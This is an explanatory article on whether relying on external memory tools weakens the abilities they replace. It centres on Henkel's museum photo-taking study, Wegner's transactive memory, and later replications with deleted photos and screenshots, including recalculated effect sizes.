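# Does relying on external memory and tools weaken the abilities they replace? Henkel's camera study, transactive memory and generative AI

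## What would it mean for a tool to weaken an ability?

Cognitive psychologists study how people use notes, calendars, cameras, computers and one another to do part of their remembering and thinking. Much of this research examines whether relying on a tool makes a person worse at what the tool does. People often cite a 2014 study by the psychologist Linda Henkel as evidence that it does. In that study, people remembered museum objects less well after photographing them than after only looking at them. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has widened the question because it can take over writing and reasoning as well as storage. The worry is much older than these machines. Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman recall in *The cost of saving* (2025) that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would weaken memory and offer only an appearance of wisdom.

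People who had to dial a friend's phone number for every call usually learned it. Someone who saves the number once and then taps a name may be unable to recite it years later. They may have lost only their knowledge of that number, or also some of their ability to learn numbers, or some broader part of their memory. Being unable to recite the number doesn't show whether either of the larger losses has happened.

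### Encoding, retrieval and offloading

Encoding is the processing that stores an experience in memory, and retrieval is bringing it back. Someone who repeats a phone number aloud, or notices that it ends in their year of birth, encodes it better than someone who glances at it while typing. Each later retrieval strengthens the memory further. Dialling from memory gave people practice at both encoding and retrieving the digits, which tapping a name does not.

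Saving the number is an instance of cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined as the use of physical action to reduce what a task requires of the mind. Their examples are setting a phone reminder for an appointment and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. The definition is broad enough to include head-tilting, which involves no device and stores nothing. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, list satellite navigation, written notes, photographs and internet searches as further examples. An action counts as offloading if it makes the current task less demanding, whether or not it harms the person later.

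The benefit can be large. In one task that Gilbert and colleagues describe, participants drag numbered circles off a screen in order, while remembering to drag certain ones to a particular edge when their turn comes. Working from memory, people typically get 50 to 60 per cent of these special circles right. If they set reminders by moving each special circle close to its edge in advance, they typically get 90 to 100 per cent right.

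Those higher scores belong to the person and the reminder together. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) distinguish such effects *with* technology from effects *of* technology, which are the effects on the mind of having used it. They thought little was known about the second kind. To measure it, researchers have to look at unaided performance, or how well someone does the task without the tool. Aided and unaided performance can move in opposite directions. A contact list lets its owner call several hundred people, but may well reduce the number the owner could call from memory.

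### Transactive memory

People also offload remembering onto each other. The social psychologist Daniel Wegner described this in the mid-1980s as transactive memory, in which people divide up what they remember and each person knows who holds which information. Later versions also count devices, such as internet-connected computers, among the holders. "You just have to remember who knows it," Wegner said in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*.

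The model came from computing. Computers with separate memories can share their contents if each one keeps a directory, a short, current record of what the others hold. People's memories are also separate, so people who share what they remember need directories too. In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1995) named three processes that maintain such a system: directory updating (learning who knows what), information allocation (assigning new items to members of the group) and retrieval coordination (planning how to get an item back).

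Suppose that Ana and Ben live together and that Ana deals with the plumber. Ben's directory records that she does. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, suggest that people first guess who knows what from stereotypes about age or sex, then improve on those guesses by explicit agreement, by finding out what the other person is good at, and by noticing who had access to the information, for instance who took the call. When the plumber changes numbers, Ana learns the new one or writes it down. Ben hears it too but makes no effort to remember it, and when a pipe bursts he asks Ana.

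The partners save effort because Ben doesn't know the number. If both learned every number, they would do the work twice. Wegner and a co-author argue in *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories*, published in Scientific American, that people who hand over some kinds of information can use part of the effort they save to learn their own areas in more depth, which gives everyone in the group access to more than they could have learned alone. Harris, Sutton and colleagues (2022) likewise describe the advantage as a shared load with limited redundancy in *Ageing Together*, a study of 58 long-married couples.

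If a psychologist tested Ben alone and asked for the plumber's number, he would score zero. The owner of the contact list would also score zero, as would a man with a failing memory, so the score does not show whose memory is failing. In a healthy system of this kind, people would forget what their partner or phone stores, so forgetting alone neither shows damage nor rules it out.

Wegner and colleagues tested whether couples really work this way. They recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together and paired the rest with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences in silence, expecting a joint test. Every sentence contained an underlined item from one of seven categories, such as food, history or television. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the experimenters separated the partners and asked each to write down every item they could recall. Counting items that at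 least one partner remembered, couples averaged 31.40 and strangers 27.64. In other pairs, the experimenters told each person which categories to take charge of, and couples averaged 23.75 while strangers averaged 30.14. Wegner and colleagues suggest that couples already had an unspoken division of labour, which the imposed one disrupted.

The reversal is the firmer of these results. The advantage of real couples without instructions was significant only on a one-tailed test, and Wegner and colleagues themselves call it "not particularly robust". (The paper also reports the strangers' average inconsistently, as 27.64 in one passage and 25.43 in another.) The experiment offers little evidence that people stop remembering the items their partner covers. Without instructions, members of real couples individually recalled more items than strangers did, 18.90 against 16.31, so having a familiar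 partner did not lower average individual recall. Partners did recall largely different items, with about 5 in common and 23 that only one of them remembered, but these averages include the pairs of strangers, so a shared history cannot be assumed to explain the difference. The idea that Ben forgets because Ana remembers therefore rests here mostly on the theory's logic. Later experiments with computers and cameras tested it more directly.

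Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), in *Digital amnesia*, stress that dividing up knowledge in such a system helps only while people can still reach the other members and remember what each of them knows. Wegner and colleagues similarly remarked that after a separation, the person left behind suddenly has to be the expert on everything the partner used to handle. Written notes carry the same risk. According to a review of laboratory work, *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory alone. Someone whose phone dies at a station and who can't call home has the same problem, though they could probably learn the number that evening.

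### Four kinds of loss

People mean different things by a weakened ability, and each meaning requires different evidence, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of loss.

**Item forgetting** is poorer memory for the information that someone stored externally. For example, a person cannot recite a friend's number because it is saved in their phone. To show this, an experimenter needs to test memory for stored items and for comparable items that were not stored. One could show people twenty new numbers, have them save ten and only read the other ten, then collect the phones and ask for all twenty. Lurie and colleagues used this design with works of art. Their participants photographed some pictures and only looked at others, spent twenty minutes colouring, and then tried to pick out each picture from a set of three similar ones.

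A difference on such a test is weak evidence about what the person *could* have remembered. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025) compares offloading to directed forgetting, a procedure in which the experimenter marks each item to be remembered or forgotten. People later recall fewer of the items marked for forgetting, and a leading explanation is that they stop working to encode or maintain what they no longer need. If saving a number in a phone has the same effect, the phone's owner has not made the effort to remember that number but could still make it for the next one.

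**Forgone learning** occurs when someone doesn't acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. For example, a child who has always had a contact list may never need to break a phone number into chunks or rehearse it, and so never learns how. The child's ability hasn't declined, because it never developed. The right experiment compares learners with and without the tool, preferably after random assignment, by testing both groups unaided on numbers that are new to all of them. Scores from the practice period are unsuitable because they measure the learner and the phone together. Testing the same children before and after is also not enough, because a group with phones might improve over a year but still improve less than it would have without them.

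**Skill loss** is a decline in a skill the person once had. For example, an adult who used to learn a phone number after dialling it twice might need ten attempts after fifteen years of tapping names instead. The basic test measures how well skilled users learn new numbers before and after they come to rely on the tool. Fifteen years of ageing could cause the same decline, so researchers also need to test similar people who kept dialling. Comparing heavy and light users at a single point in time can mislead. Gilbert and colleagues report that people with poorer memories set more reminders, so heavy users might score lower even if their tools had done them no harm.

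A drop in performance after a tool is taken away is also hard to interpret. *Let it go* (2026), a study of trusted reminders, notes that the drop may come from reduced effort at encoding, but could also arise at retrieval, because people had come to rely on the reminder as a cue or because its absence surprised them. A fairer test of skill would warn people that they will lose their phone and give them a chance to learn the numbers stored in it. Someone who still could not learn them would have lost more than someone who was taken by surprise.

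Writers on medicine have recently made the same distinction, calling the loss of a skill "deskilling" and the failure to gain it "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) credits both terms, along with "mis-skilling", to Berzin and Topol. *AI In Dental Education* (2026) describes never-skilling as a risk for trainees and deskilling as a risk for experienced clinicians. That division is a little too simple, since, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, an experienced clinician may still have a weak grasp of a particular condition. Mis-skilling means learning something wrong from a tool's errors. The equivalent here would be memorising a number that the phone has stored with two digits swapped, which needs a separate test.

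**A decline in general ability** would extend beyond phone numbers to broad capacities such as memory or reasoning. The owner of the contact list would become worse at remembering stories, for example, or at following an argument. This is the most alarming of the four claims and the hardest to test. Researchers would have to measure people on tasks unrelated to the tool, before and after a long period of use, and compare them with people who had not used the tool.

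Some short experiments have tested how saving information affects performance on unrelated tasks. In one by Runge and colleagues, which Fabrizio and colleagues describe, participants studied word lists that they either saved for later or saw deleted. After saving a list, they did better on arithmetic problems and learned the next list better, apparently because saving had freed some mental capacity for the next few minutes. This result doesn't show what years of saving might do. Wegner acknowledged to Harvard Magazine that nobody yet knew how computers and search engines affected logical thinking, though he expected the overall effect to be good and compared them to calculators in the classroom.

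The four losses may still contribute to one another. Each number a person saves straight to the phone is a missed chance to practise learning numbers, so enough item forgetting could in principle lead to skill loss or, in a child, to forgone learning. A student who retains few facts about a subject may also have trouble thinking critically about it, because reasoning needs facts to work on. It is plausible that a small loss leads to a larger one in these ways, but researchers have to test the larger loss directly to find out whether this happens.

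## What did Henkel's museum experiments find?

In *Point-and-Shoot Memories* (2013), Linda Henkel studied how taking a photo affects memory when people do not see the photo again. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what happens when people look back at their photos, and had found that photos make good reminders. Henkel ran both experiments in the Bellarmine Museum of Art at Fairfield University in Connecticut, where she worked. The paper came out online in December 2013 and in print in 2014, so most writers date it 2014.

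Henkel saw reasons to expect that photographing an object could either help or hurt people's memory of it. Framing a shot might focus attention on the object, and people generally remember actions they performed better than actions they only watched or thought about. But handling a camera might draw attention away from the object, or people might rely on the camera's record instead of remembering the object themselves.

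### The first experiment

Twenty-eight undergraduates toured the museum in the first experiment, and 27 of them took the memory test. Each practised with a digital camera and then went round individually with an experimenter. Henkel told them in advance that they would photograph some objects and only look at others, and that they would later answer questions about what the works looked like. This gave them a reason to pay attention to every object.

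The tour included 30 objects, among them paintings, sculptures, pottery, tools and jewels. At each stop the student read the object's name aloud from a list, walked up to it and looked at it for 20 seconds. The experimenter then asked the student either to photograph the whole object or to keep looking at it for another ten seconds. Each student photographed 15 objects and observed the other 15. Henkel used two versions of the tour with the assignments swapped, so that an unusually memorable object would not favour one condition.

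The students came back the next day for several tests. They began by writing down every object they could remember. They then saw the names of the 30 objects mixed with ten plausible names that were not from the tour, and marked each as photographed, observed or new. For each object they said had been on the tour, they answered a four-choice question about its appearance. One question was whether a Tang Dynasty warrior held a shield, a spear, his helmet or nothing. Finally, they repeated the recognition test with pictures of the objects as well as their names.

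Students correctly answered 55 per cent of the detail questions about objects they had photographed and 64 per cent of those about objects they had only observed. Guessing would produce 25 per cent. Henkel named this poorer memory for photographed objects the photo-taking-impairment effect.

Students were less able to say what the photographed objects looked like, but the differences on the other measures were smaller. Averaged over the two recognition tests, students recognised 88 per cent of the photographed objects and 91 per cent of the observed ones. With 15 objects of each kind, that is a difference of less than half an object per person. When students listed objects without a prompt, they recalled 47 per cent of the photographed ones and 48 per cent of the observed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Henkel's summary that people remembered fewer of the photographed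 objects therefore depends on the recognition tests.

The comparison may have been unfair because students had less time to study the objects they photographed. They looked at each observed object for 30 uninterrupted seconds, but at each photographed object for only 20 seconds before spending ten seconds lining up the shot. Henkel raised this problem and designed the second experiment to remove it.

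### The second experiment and the zoom result

In the second experiment, 46 undergraduates looked at each of 27 objects for 25 seconds. They then photographed nine of the objects as a whole, photographed another nine by zooming in on a part the experimenter named, such as a statue's head or feet, and moved on from the remaining nine without taking a picture. Because they took the photos after the 25 seconds, they spent more time with the photographed objects than with the others. In pilot tests, taking a picture took about five or six seconds, and zooming in on a part did not take reliably longer than photographing the whole object.

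The next day's test had two detail questions about each object. For the zoomed objects, one question was about the part in the photograph and the other was about a part outside it. Students also marked on a map which of the museum's four rooms each object had been in.

| Correct answers in the second experiment | Photographed whole | Zoomed in on a part | Only observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual details | 38% | 46% | 44% |
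| Room where the object stood | 67% | 45% | 74% |
| Recognised as part of the tour | 83% | 86% | 87% |

The impairment appeared again for objects photographed whole, so a shortage of viewing time cannot be the full explanation. It was smaller than before, at six percentage points on the detail questions, or about one question in 17. (Scores were lower all round in this experiment, which used different questions, so the percentages are comparable only within it.)

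When students zoomed in, their memory for detail did not suffer, even though they handled the camera for about as long as when they took photos without zooming, and still ended up with a photograph. So neither using a camera nor having a photograph is enough by itself to make people forget what an object looks like.

The result counts against the simplest version of the idea that people rely on the camera instead of their own memory. If students stopped remembering whatever the camera had recorded, they should have done worst on the detail they had just photographed in close-up. They answered 48 per cent of those questions correctly, against 45 per cent for details outside the frame, and the difference was not significant. But being told to photograph a warrior's hands may make a person study them, and this extra study could outweigh any forgetting caused by relying on the camera. Henkel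 had no condition in which students examined one part closely without photographing it, so her data cannot separate the effect of the zoom from the effect of the instruction.

Henkel thought that aiming at one part made students attend to the whole object. She compared this with boundary extension, a common error in which people remember a picture as having shown slightly more than it did, apparently because they grasp the larger scene while looking at part of it. Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017) suggest more simply, in *Photographic Memory*, that zooming in probably increased attention to the visual side of the experience.

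However, students were worse at remembering where an object was if they had zoomed in on it. They placed 74 per cent of the observed objects in the right room, 67 per cent of those they had photographed whole and 45 per cent of those they had zoomed in on. Out of nine objects, that is between six and seven for the observed ones and about four for the zoomed ones. The 29-point gap between observed and zoomed objects is by far the largest between any two conditions in the paper. Henkel suggested that students paid more attention to the object when they zoomed in, and less to its surroundings.

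Later work on attention makes this plausible. Hall and Geng (2024), in *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory*, showed 15 computer-generated scenes to two groups of 36 students. One group had to find a particular object in each scene while memorising it, and the other only had to memorise it. When both groups drew the scenes from memory, 62 per cent of the searchers' drawings had lost material from around the edges, compared with 45 per cent of the others. Searchers were also less likely to draw an object the further it had been from their target. The study supports Henkel's suggestion only by analogy, because nobody took a photograph, but it does show that close attention to one thing can leave a person with a poorer memory of what lay around it. The result is a little hard to square with her comparison to boundary extension, since the searchers'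 remembered scenes mostly shrank. Both could be right if attention spreads across a whole object but stops at its edge.

### Checking the statistics

The paper's printed effect sizes and one of its significance tests need correcting. Neither correction removes the main result, but both affect how strong it looks.

Henkel tested most of her differences with an *F* ratio, which compares the variation in scores between conditions with the variation left over as error. The larger the *F*, the harder it is to put the difference down to chance. Beside each significant *F* she printed an effect size called eta squared. For designs like hers, researchers usually report partial eta squared, which is the variation due to the condition as a share of that variation plus the error. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a formula for recovering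 it from a published result:

partial eta squared = (*F* × df₁) / (*F* × df₁ + df₂)

Here df₁ and df₂ are the degrees of freedom, the two numbers in brackets after *F*, which reflect the number of conditions and participants. For the detail questions in the first experiment, Henkel reported *F*(1, 26) = 10.95, so the formula gives 10.95 / (10.95 + 26), or about .30, but the paper reports .42.

The printed number matches 10.95 / 26, which omits the effect from the denominator. Most of the other printed values also fit this ratio of effect to error. The mistake inflates large effects more than small ones.

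| Result | *F* | Printed eta squared | Recalculated partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, visual details | *F*(1, 26) = 10.95 | .42 | .30 |
| Experiment 1, recognition | *F*(1, 26) = 4.06 | .16 | .14 |
| Experiment 2, visual details | *F*(2, 90) = 5.15 | .11 | .10 |
| Experiment 2, location | *F*(2, 90) = 32.68 | .73 | .42 |
| Experiment 2, recognition | *F*(2, 90) = 4.03 | .09 | .08 |

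Even the corrected .30 makes the effect sound larger than it is. Lakens explains that partial eta squared is usually higher when the same people take part in every condition, as they did here, because the calculation leaves out stable differences between people. The effect size *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, is easier to interpret. The standard errors in the paper imply that individual detail scores in the first experiment had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the nine-point gap is a *d* of roughly 0.6. The six-point gap in the second experiment is a *d* of roughly 0.35. Both values are approximate because the published figures are rounded. By the usual rule of thumb (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large), these are small to medium effects.

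The second correction concerns the recognition result in the first experiment. Henkel used the conventional threshold of .05, which counts a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. She reported *F*(1, 26) = 4.06, with a probability of .05, as significant. With those degrees of freedom, *F* has to reach about 4.23. The actual probability is about .054, so the result narrowly misses her threshold.

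The difference between p-values of .054 and .049 matters little in itself, but the three-point gap in recognition was the first experiment's only evidence that students remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed. The second experiment supports this claim better, with a statistically significant four-point gap between objects photographed whole and objects only observed. The evidence for a loss of visual detail is stronger, since the loss was significant in both experiments and the error in the effect sizes does not affect those tests.

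### Henkel's explanation

Henkel suggested two ways that taking a photograph could harm memory. The first was divided attention, because a person operating a camera may take in less of what is in front of them, like someone who talks on the phone while walking or uses a laptop during a lecture. The second was reliance on the camera, for which she cited an experiment by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who had found that people were less likely to remember information they expected to be able to look up later.

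She linked this reliance to directed forgetting and suggested that taking a photo might work as a signal to "dismiss and forget". She favoured this account in her closing discussion, writing that photographing an object seems to let people "dismiss the object from memory" and rely on the camera instead. In *No Pictures, Please*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the study, she said more broadly that people who count on the camera do not need to attend fully to the event themselves.

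The order of events in the museum gives some support to the idea that taking a photo acts as a signal to forget. Fabrizio and colleagues point out that Henkel's students looked at an object before being told to photograph it. In the second experiment, they first viewed every object for 25 seconds without interruption, whether or not they then photographed it. Distraction during the photo could not have reduced what they took in during those 25 seconds, but a signal to forget could have led them to forget it. The argument isn't conclusive, because using the camera may also have interrupted students while they were still committing the object to memory.

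Directed forgetting occurs with pictures, though the effect is modest. In an online experiment reported in *Directed forgetting of pictures of everyday objects* (Scotti and Maxcey, 2022), 62 people saw 100 pictures, each followed by the word "remember" or "forget". They later recognised 76.3 per cent of the pictures they had been told to remember and 72.0 per cent of those they had been told to forget. That gap of about four points is close to Henkel's recognition gaps of three and four points. Her effect is therefore about the size one would expect if taking a photograph worked as a signal to forget, but many other causes could produce a difference of that size.

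Henkel's students also had less reason to stop trying to remember, because she had told them to expect questions about how the works looked. She did not ask whether they thought they would have the photos during the test, so their reliance on the camera is an inference from their lower scores. Soares and Storm (2018), in *Forget in a Flash*, describe Henkel as having "speculated" about this cause. They reproduced the impairment with paintings on a computer screen, and their tests cast doubt on reliance as its main cause.

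Many later writers treat the museum study as a case of transactive memory, with the camera as the partner that holds the information. Henkel does not mention that theory in her paper, but the paper is linked to it through her citation of Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. Soares and Storm made the connection explicit, suggesting that her students may have relied on the camera as people rely on a spouse.

The comparison fits her data only loosely. Wegner's couples decided who would remember what, whereas in the museum the experimenter decided which objects the students photographed. The students also had a poor memory of what was on the camera. Asked whether they had photographed an object or only observed it, they were right for 61 per cent of the photographed objects in the first experiment. Henkel noted that such scores in the second experiment were above chance but "far from perfect". A student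 who wanted to check the warrior's hands would often have been unsure whether there was a photo to check, though she could have found out by scrolling through the camera.

### What Henkel did not test

The students did not choose what to photograph. Henkel left the effect of choosing to future research, noting that people usually photograph things they value or want to remember. Barasch and colleagues argue that choosing matters because people have to search the scene for things worth capturing, which should improve their memory of what they see. If they are right, telling people which objects to photograph would make cameras look more harmful than they are in ordinary use.

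She also did not let students look at their photos before the test. Photos can bring back a good deal when their owner looks at them again, but they are a poor substitute for memory otherwise. Henkel compared them to lecture notes, which help students more when they review them than when they only take them. She added that many people are put off by the number of digital photos they own and seldom go back to them. Her results apply best to photos that people don't look at again.

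Henkel also did not measure students' beliefs about external records, such as whether they expected to forget an object without one or generally preferred records to their own memory. The experiments therefore cannot show whether students who trusted the camera more also forgot more. She listed these beliefs as another subject for later work.

Each student took one tour and was tested the next day, so the study does not show the effects of repeated use. It also could not have detected a decline in general memory ability, because Henkel compared each student's memory for photographed objects with the same student's memory for observed ones. If years of taking photos had weakened the students' memories, their scores would probably have been lower for both kinds of object, and the difference between the two could have stayed the same. Henkel also did not test whether using a camera kept students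 from learning a skill or made them lose one. Her results are evidence only of item forgetting, since students knew less after a day about the objects they had photographed whole than about those they had only observed.

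## Is the camera effect reliable, and does offloading cause it?

Psychologists have tested for Henkel's effect repeatedly since 2014, usually with pictures of artworks on a screen instead of objects in a museum, and most have found it. *Snap & Write*, a study of students who photograph lecture slides, lists replications with smartphone cameras, on immediate and delayed tests, and on tests of visual detail and general content. In most of the studies that didn't find the effect, people chose what to photograph or captured it by clicking a button on the screen.

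The cause matters because people cite the effect as a warning about relying on devices. The warning is justified if people forget what they photograph because they trust the camera to keep it. But if they forget because they weren't paying attention, external memory has little to do with it, and fiddling with their keys in front of a painting might make them forget just as much.

### Three explanations

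Henkel's two suggested explanations, divided attention and reliance on the camera, lead to different predictions. If divided attention causes the memory loss, the loss should grow when the device is harder to use and shrink when the person also gets a good, uninterrupted look.

If people are instead offloading onto the camera, the loss should shrink when they know they won't have the photo. They should also remember whatever the photo leaves out at least as well as usual, since they can put the effort they save into remembering it.

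In 2018, Soares and Storm proposed the *attentional disengagement* account, in which taking a photo makes people less engaged with the whole experience, even after they put the camera down. This disengagement should happen whether or not the device keeps the photo and however easy the device is to use. It should also harm memory for the surroundings.

| Situation | Divided attention | Offloading | Attentional disengagement |
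|---|---|---|---|
| Person deletes the photo | Loss remains | Loss shrinks or disappears | Loss remains |
| Equal uninterrupted viewing time | Loss shrinks or disappears | Loss remains | Loss remains if the viewing comes after the photo |
| Harder capture task | Loss grows | No change | No change |
| Memory for the surroundings | Probably worse | Same or better | Worse |

More than one account could be true. Someone might disengage from a painting *because* they trust the camera, for example.

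### Deleting the photos

Soares and Storm showed 42 students 15 paintings on a computer screen for 15 seconds each. The students looked at five without photographing them, photographed five with an iPhone's camera app, and photographed five with Snapchat, an app that sends a photo to a contact without keeping it on the phone. The experimenters told them they would have the camera-app photos during a later test but not the Snapchat ones. After playing Tetris for ten minutes, the students took the test without either set of photos. They answered multiple-choice questions with four options about details, such as what the instructor was cutting in Rembrandt's *The Anatomy Lesson*.

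Students did worse on paintings they had photographed with the ordinary camera than on those they had only observed (*d* = 0.70), and worse still on those they had photographed with Snapchat (*d* = 1.21). If offloading caused the loss, Snapchat should have done less harm than the ordinary camera, because it doesn't keep the photos. But students seemed to take longer to use Snapchat, which left them less of their 15 seconds to look at the painting. Some may also have doubted that the app would not keep their photos.

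A second experiment dealt with both problems. Fifty-one students deleted some of the photos themselves, and the 15 seconds of viewing began only after they had finished with the phone. The loss was *d* = 0.58 for photos they kept and 0.61 for photos they deleted, with no reliable difference. Since the students had at least as much time with the photographed paintings as with the others, reduced viewing time cannot explain the loss.

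These values look larger than those in later papers partly because of how Soares and Storm calculated them. When the same people take part in every condition, researchers can divide the average difference between conditions by the spread of the scores or by the spread of the differences across people. The screenshot studies described below used the second method, for which *d* = *t* / √*n*, where *t* is the test statistic and *n* is the number of people. The same method gives losses in the second experiment of 2.30 / √51 = 0.32 for kept photos and 2.92 / √51 = 0.41 for deleted ones.

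A sample of 51 is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from deleting photos. The experiment is good evidence that offloading is not the whole cause of the camera effect, but weaker evidence that it contributes nothing.

Soares and Storm suggested that people might stay disengaged after putting the phone down because of a "metacognitive illusion", in which taking a photo makes them feel that they have already taken in the painting. When they asked 31 of the students how taking photos affects memory, 52 per cent thought it helped and 19 per cent thought it did harm. However, in *Photo-Takers Predict Item-Level Costs, but Global Benefits, to Memory*, Soares and Storm (2020) reported that people predicted worse memory for photographed objects when they judged them one at a time, and predicted a benefit only when asked about photography in general. This fits poorly with the proposed illusion,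 which should occur while a person is looking at a particular painting.

### Several photos and separate groups

In all the experiments described so far, each person photographed some objects and only looked at others. The gap could exist because photographing some objects *improved* memory for the others, for instance by freeing effort for them. Soares and Storm (2022), in *Does taking multiple photos lead to a photo-taking-impairment effect?*, tested this by having some people photograph every painting and others photograph none. They also tested whether taking five photos of a painting would protect memory, as zooming in had done for Henkel's students.

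| Design | People | Loss after one photo (*d*) | Loss after five photos (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people in every condition | 60 | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Separate groups | 96 | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| Separate groups, five different photos | 243 | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| All three combined | 399 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

People who photographed every painting did worse on the memory test than people who had no camera. Photographing a painting therefore lowers memory for it even when there are no unphotographed paintings to contrast it with. The experimenters had also warned everyone that they would not have their photos during the test, so nobody had a good reason to rely on the photos.

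Taking five photos of a painting harmed memory more than taking one. Offloading could explain this, since five photos make a more dependable record, but a simpler explanation is that people had less time to look. In the two experiments with separate groups, each painting stayed on the screen for only ten seconds, including the time spent taking photos, which left little time for looking if someone took five.

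The loss after a single photo, which is closest to what Henkel measured, was significant in only one of the three experiments, though it was significant when Soares and Storm combined all three. They had not preregistered the studies (publicly recorded their plans before collecting data).

### Screenshots

Taking a screenshot requires only pressing a button or two, with no aiming or framing. If divided attention causes the loss, screenshots should do less harm than photos. Lurie and colleagues tested this with the three-picture recognition task described earlier, in which guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time. They did not tell students that their memory would be tested, and let them move through the artworks at their own pace.

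They began by comparing devices. Thirty-eight students correctly recognised 78 per cent of the pictures they had only viewed, 65 per cent of those they had photographed with an unfamiliar tablet and 63 per cent of those they had photographed with their own phone. Photographing reduced recognition by similar amounts with the tablet (*d* = 0.59) and the phone (*d* = 0.55), although the tablet was more awkward to use.

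In the next study, 39 students viewed some pictures on a computer, photographed others with the tablet, and took screenshots of the rest by pressing three marked keys. They recognised 76 per cent of the viewed pictures, 63 per cent of the photographed ones and 54 per cent of the screenshotted ones. Compared with viewing, photographing lowered recognition by *d* = 0.76 and taking screenshots by *d* = 1.00. If students guessed at random when they did not remember a picture, the share they remembered was (score − 1/3) / (2/3), or about 64 per cent for viewed pictures and 31 per cent for screenshotted ones. On that rough estimate, taking a screenshot halved the share they remembered.

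The finding that screenshots are worse than photos rests on this one comparison. Lurie and colleagues acknowledged that students may have looked down at the unfamiliar keys instead of at the art. Students also spent about seven seconds on each picture they photographed and only three and a half on each one they screenshotted, so they may have seen more of the photographed ones. When 28 other students used their own phones, they scored 54 per cent on pictures they screenshotted and 69 per cent on pictures they only viewed. That gap is about the same as the gaps for photographs in the earlier studies. It is safer to conclude that screenshots do roughly as much harm as photos. Since screenshots are easier to take, this is still evidence against divided attention as the main cause.

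Lurie and colleagues compare the size of the loss to the memory deficit of people with amnesia. The comparison applies to a test score and could mislead, because amnesia affects memory for new experiences in general. These students remembered the pictures they had only viewed much better than the ones they had captured in the same session.

### Seven experiments in search of a benefit

If people offload when they take a screenshot, they should get some benefit in exchange for what they forget. Fabrizio and colleagues recruited 892 students for seven preregistered experiments to look for this benefit.

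| Experiment | People analysed | Viewed, correct | Screenshotted, correct | Loss (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic effect | 33 | about 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2. Memory for how they saw each picture | 69 | 78% | 70% | 0.66 |
| 3. Arithmetic afterwards (separate groups) | 129 | 88% | 61% | about 1.8 |
| 4. Learning a second set (separate groups) | 126 | 74% | 56% | about 1.1 |
| 5. Recalling a second set (separate groups) | 125 | 11% | 7% | about 0.6 |
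| 6. Expecting a test or not | 105 | 78% | 74% | about 0.25 |
| 7. Expecting a test today or in a month | 179 | 75% | 68% | about 0.45 |

(The approximate values of *d* are calculated from the published averages or test statistics. The fifth experiment asked students to write down what they remembered, so its scores are much lower. For the fourth and fifth, the table compares the groups on the first set of pictures.)

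The loss appeared every time, but it ranged from about three percentage points to 27. Much of this variation matches differences in design, since the largest losses came from comparing separate groups. But the first and sixth experiments used the same pictures and almost the same procedure, and their gaps were about 11 and three points. The direction of the effect is reliable in this laboratory, but no single figure describes how much people forget.

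Taking screenshots had no clear benefit in the third and fourth experiments. In the third, students who had taken screenshots solved 10.4 arithmetic problems in a minute, fewer than the 11.6 solved by those who had only viewed the art, though the difference was not significant. In the fourth, taking screenshots of one set of pictures did not help students recognise the next set.

Only the fifth experiment showed any sign of a gain. Students who had screenshotted the first set of drawings recalled 18.7 per cent of the second set, compared with 15.6 per cent for students who had only viewed the first. This difference appeared only when the researchers counted drawings that students had listed under the wrong set. It was statistically significant, but in a supplementary analysis the data were almost equally likely with or without a real benefit.

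The last two experiments gave students better reasons to offload. In the sixth, some knew that a memory test was coming, and the loss was no larger for them. In the seventh, the researchers falsely promised everyone a chance to review their screenshots, then told one group to expect the test in a month and another to expect it the same day. Students who were offloading deliberately should have relied more on screenshots when the test was a month away, because they could plan to review them closer to the time. The loss was seven points in the month group and six in the same-day group. Students do not seem to have been using screenshots as a deliberate memory strategy.

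Fabrizio and colleagues favour attentional disengagement, mainly because of their second experiment, in which they asked students whether they had viewed or screenshotted each picture. Students were right for 71 per cent of the viewed pictures but only 54 per cent of the screenshotted ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If students had been offloading, they should have been more accurate for the screenshotted pictures, because a stored record is useful only to someone who remembers storing it.

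A bias in how students answered could produce the same pattern. Judging by the scores, they answered "viewed" for about 59 per cent of the pictures, although they had viewed only half. Someone who says "viewed" whenever they are unsure will score higher on viewed pictures than on screenshotted ones, even if they remember the circumstances of both equally well. Henkel's finding that people were worse at remembering which room photographed objects were in is better evidence that memory for the surroundings suffers, though divided attention would explain that too.

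### Studies that did not find the effect

*Does Taking Photographs Impair Your Memory?* (Braun, Croes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the photo-deletion experiment online. Participants clicked a camera icon instead of using a physical camera, then looked at the painting for another 15 seconds. The 107 people in the analysis correctly answered, on average, 5.7 out of ten detail questions about paintings they had only observed, and 5.8 both for those they thought they had saved and for those they thought they had deleted. The study was preregistered and large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size found earlier.

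Braun and colleagues concluded that attentional disengagement causes the impairment. They use the term to mean a shift of attention from the painting to the camera, which they expect to increase when the camera is harder to use. Lurie and colleagues and Fabrizio and colleagues call that divided attention. By the latter two groups' definitions, the result supports divided attention and counts against disengagement, because people who believed they were taking a photo should have disengaged however easy the camera was to use. Braun and colleagues also describe a campus tour in which people remembered less after taking photos by hand but not when a wearable camera took them automatically.

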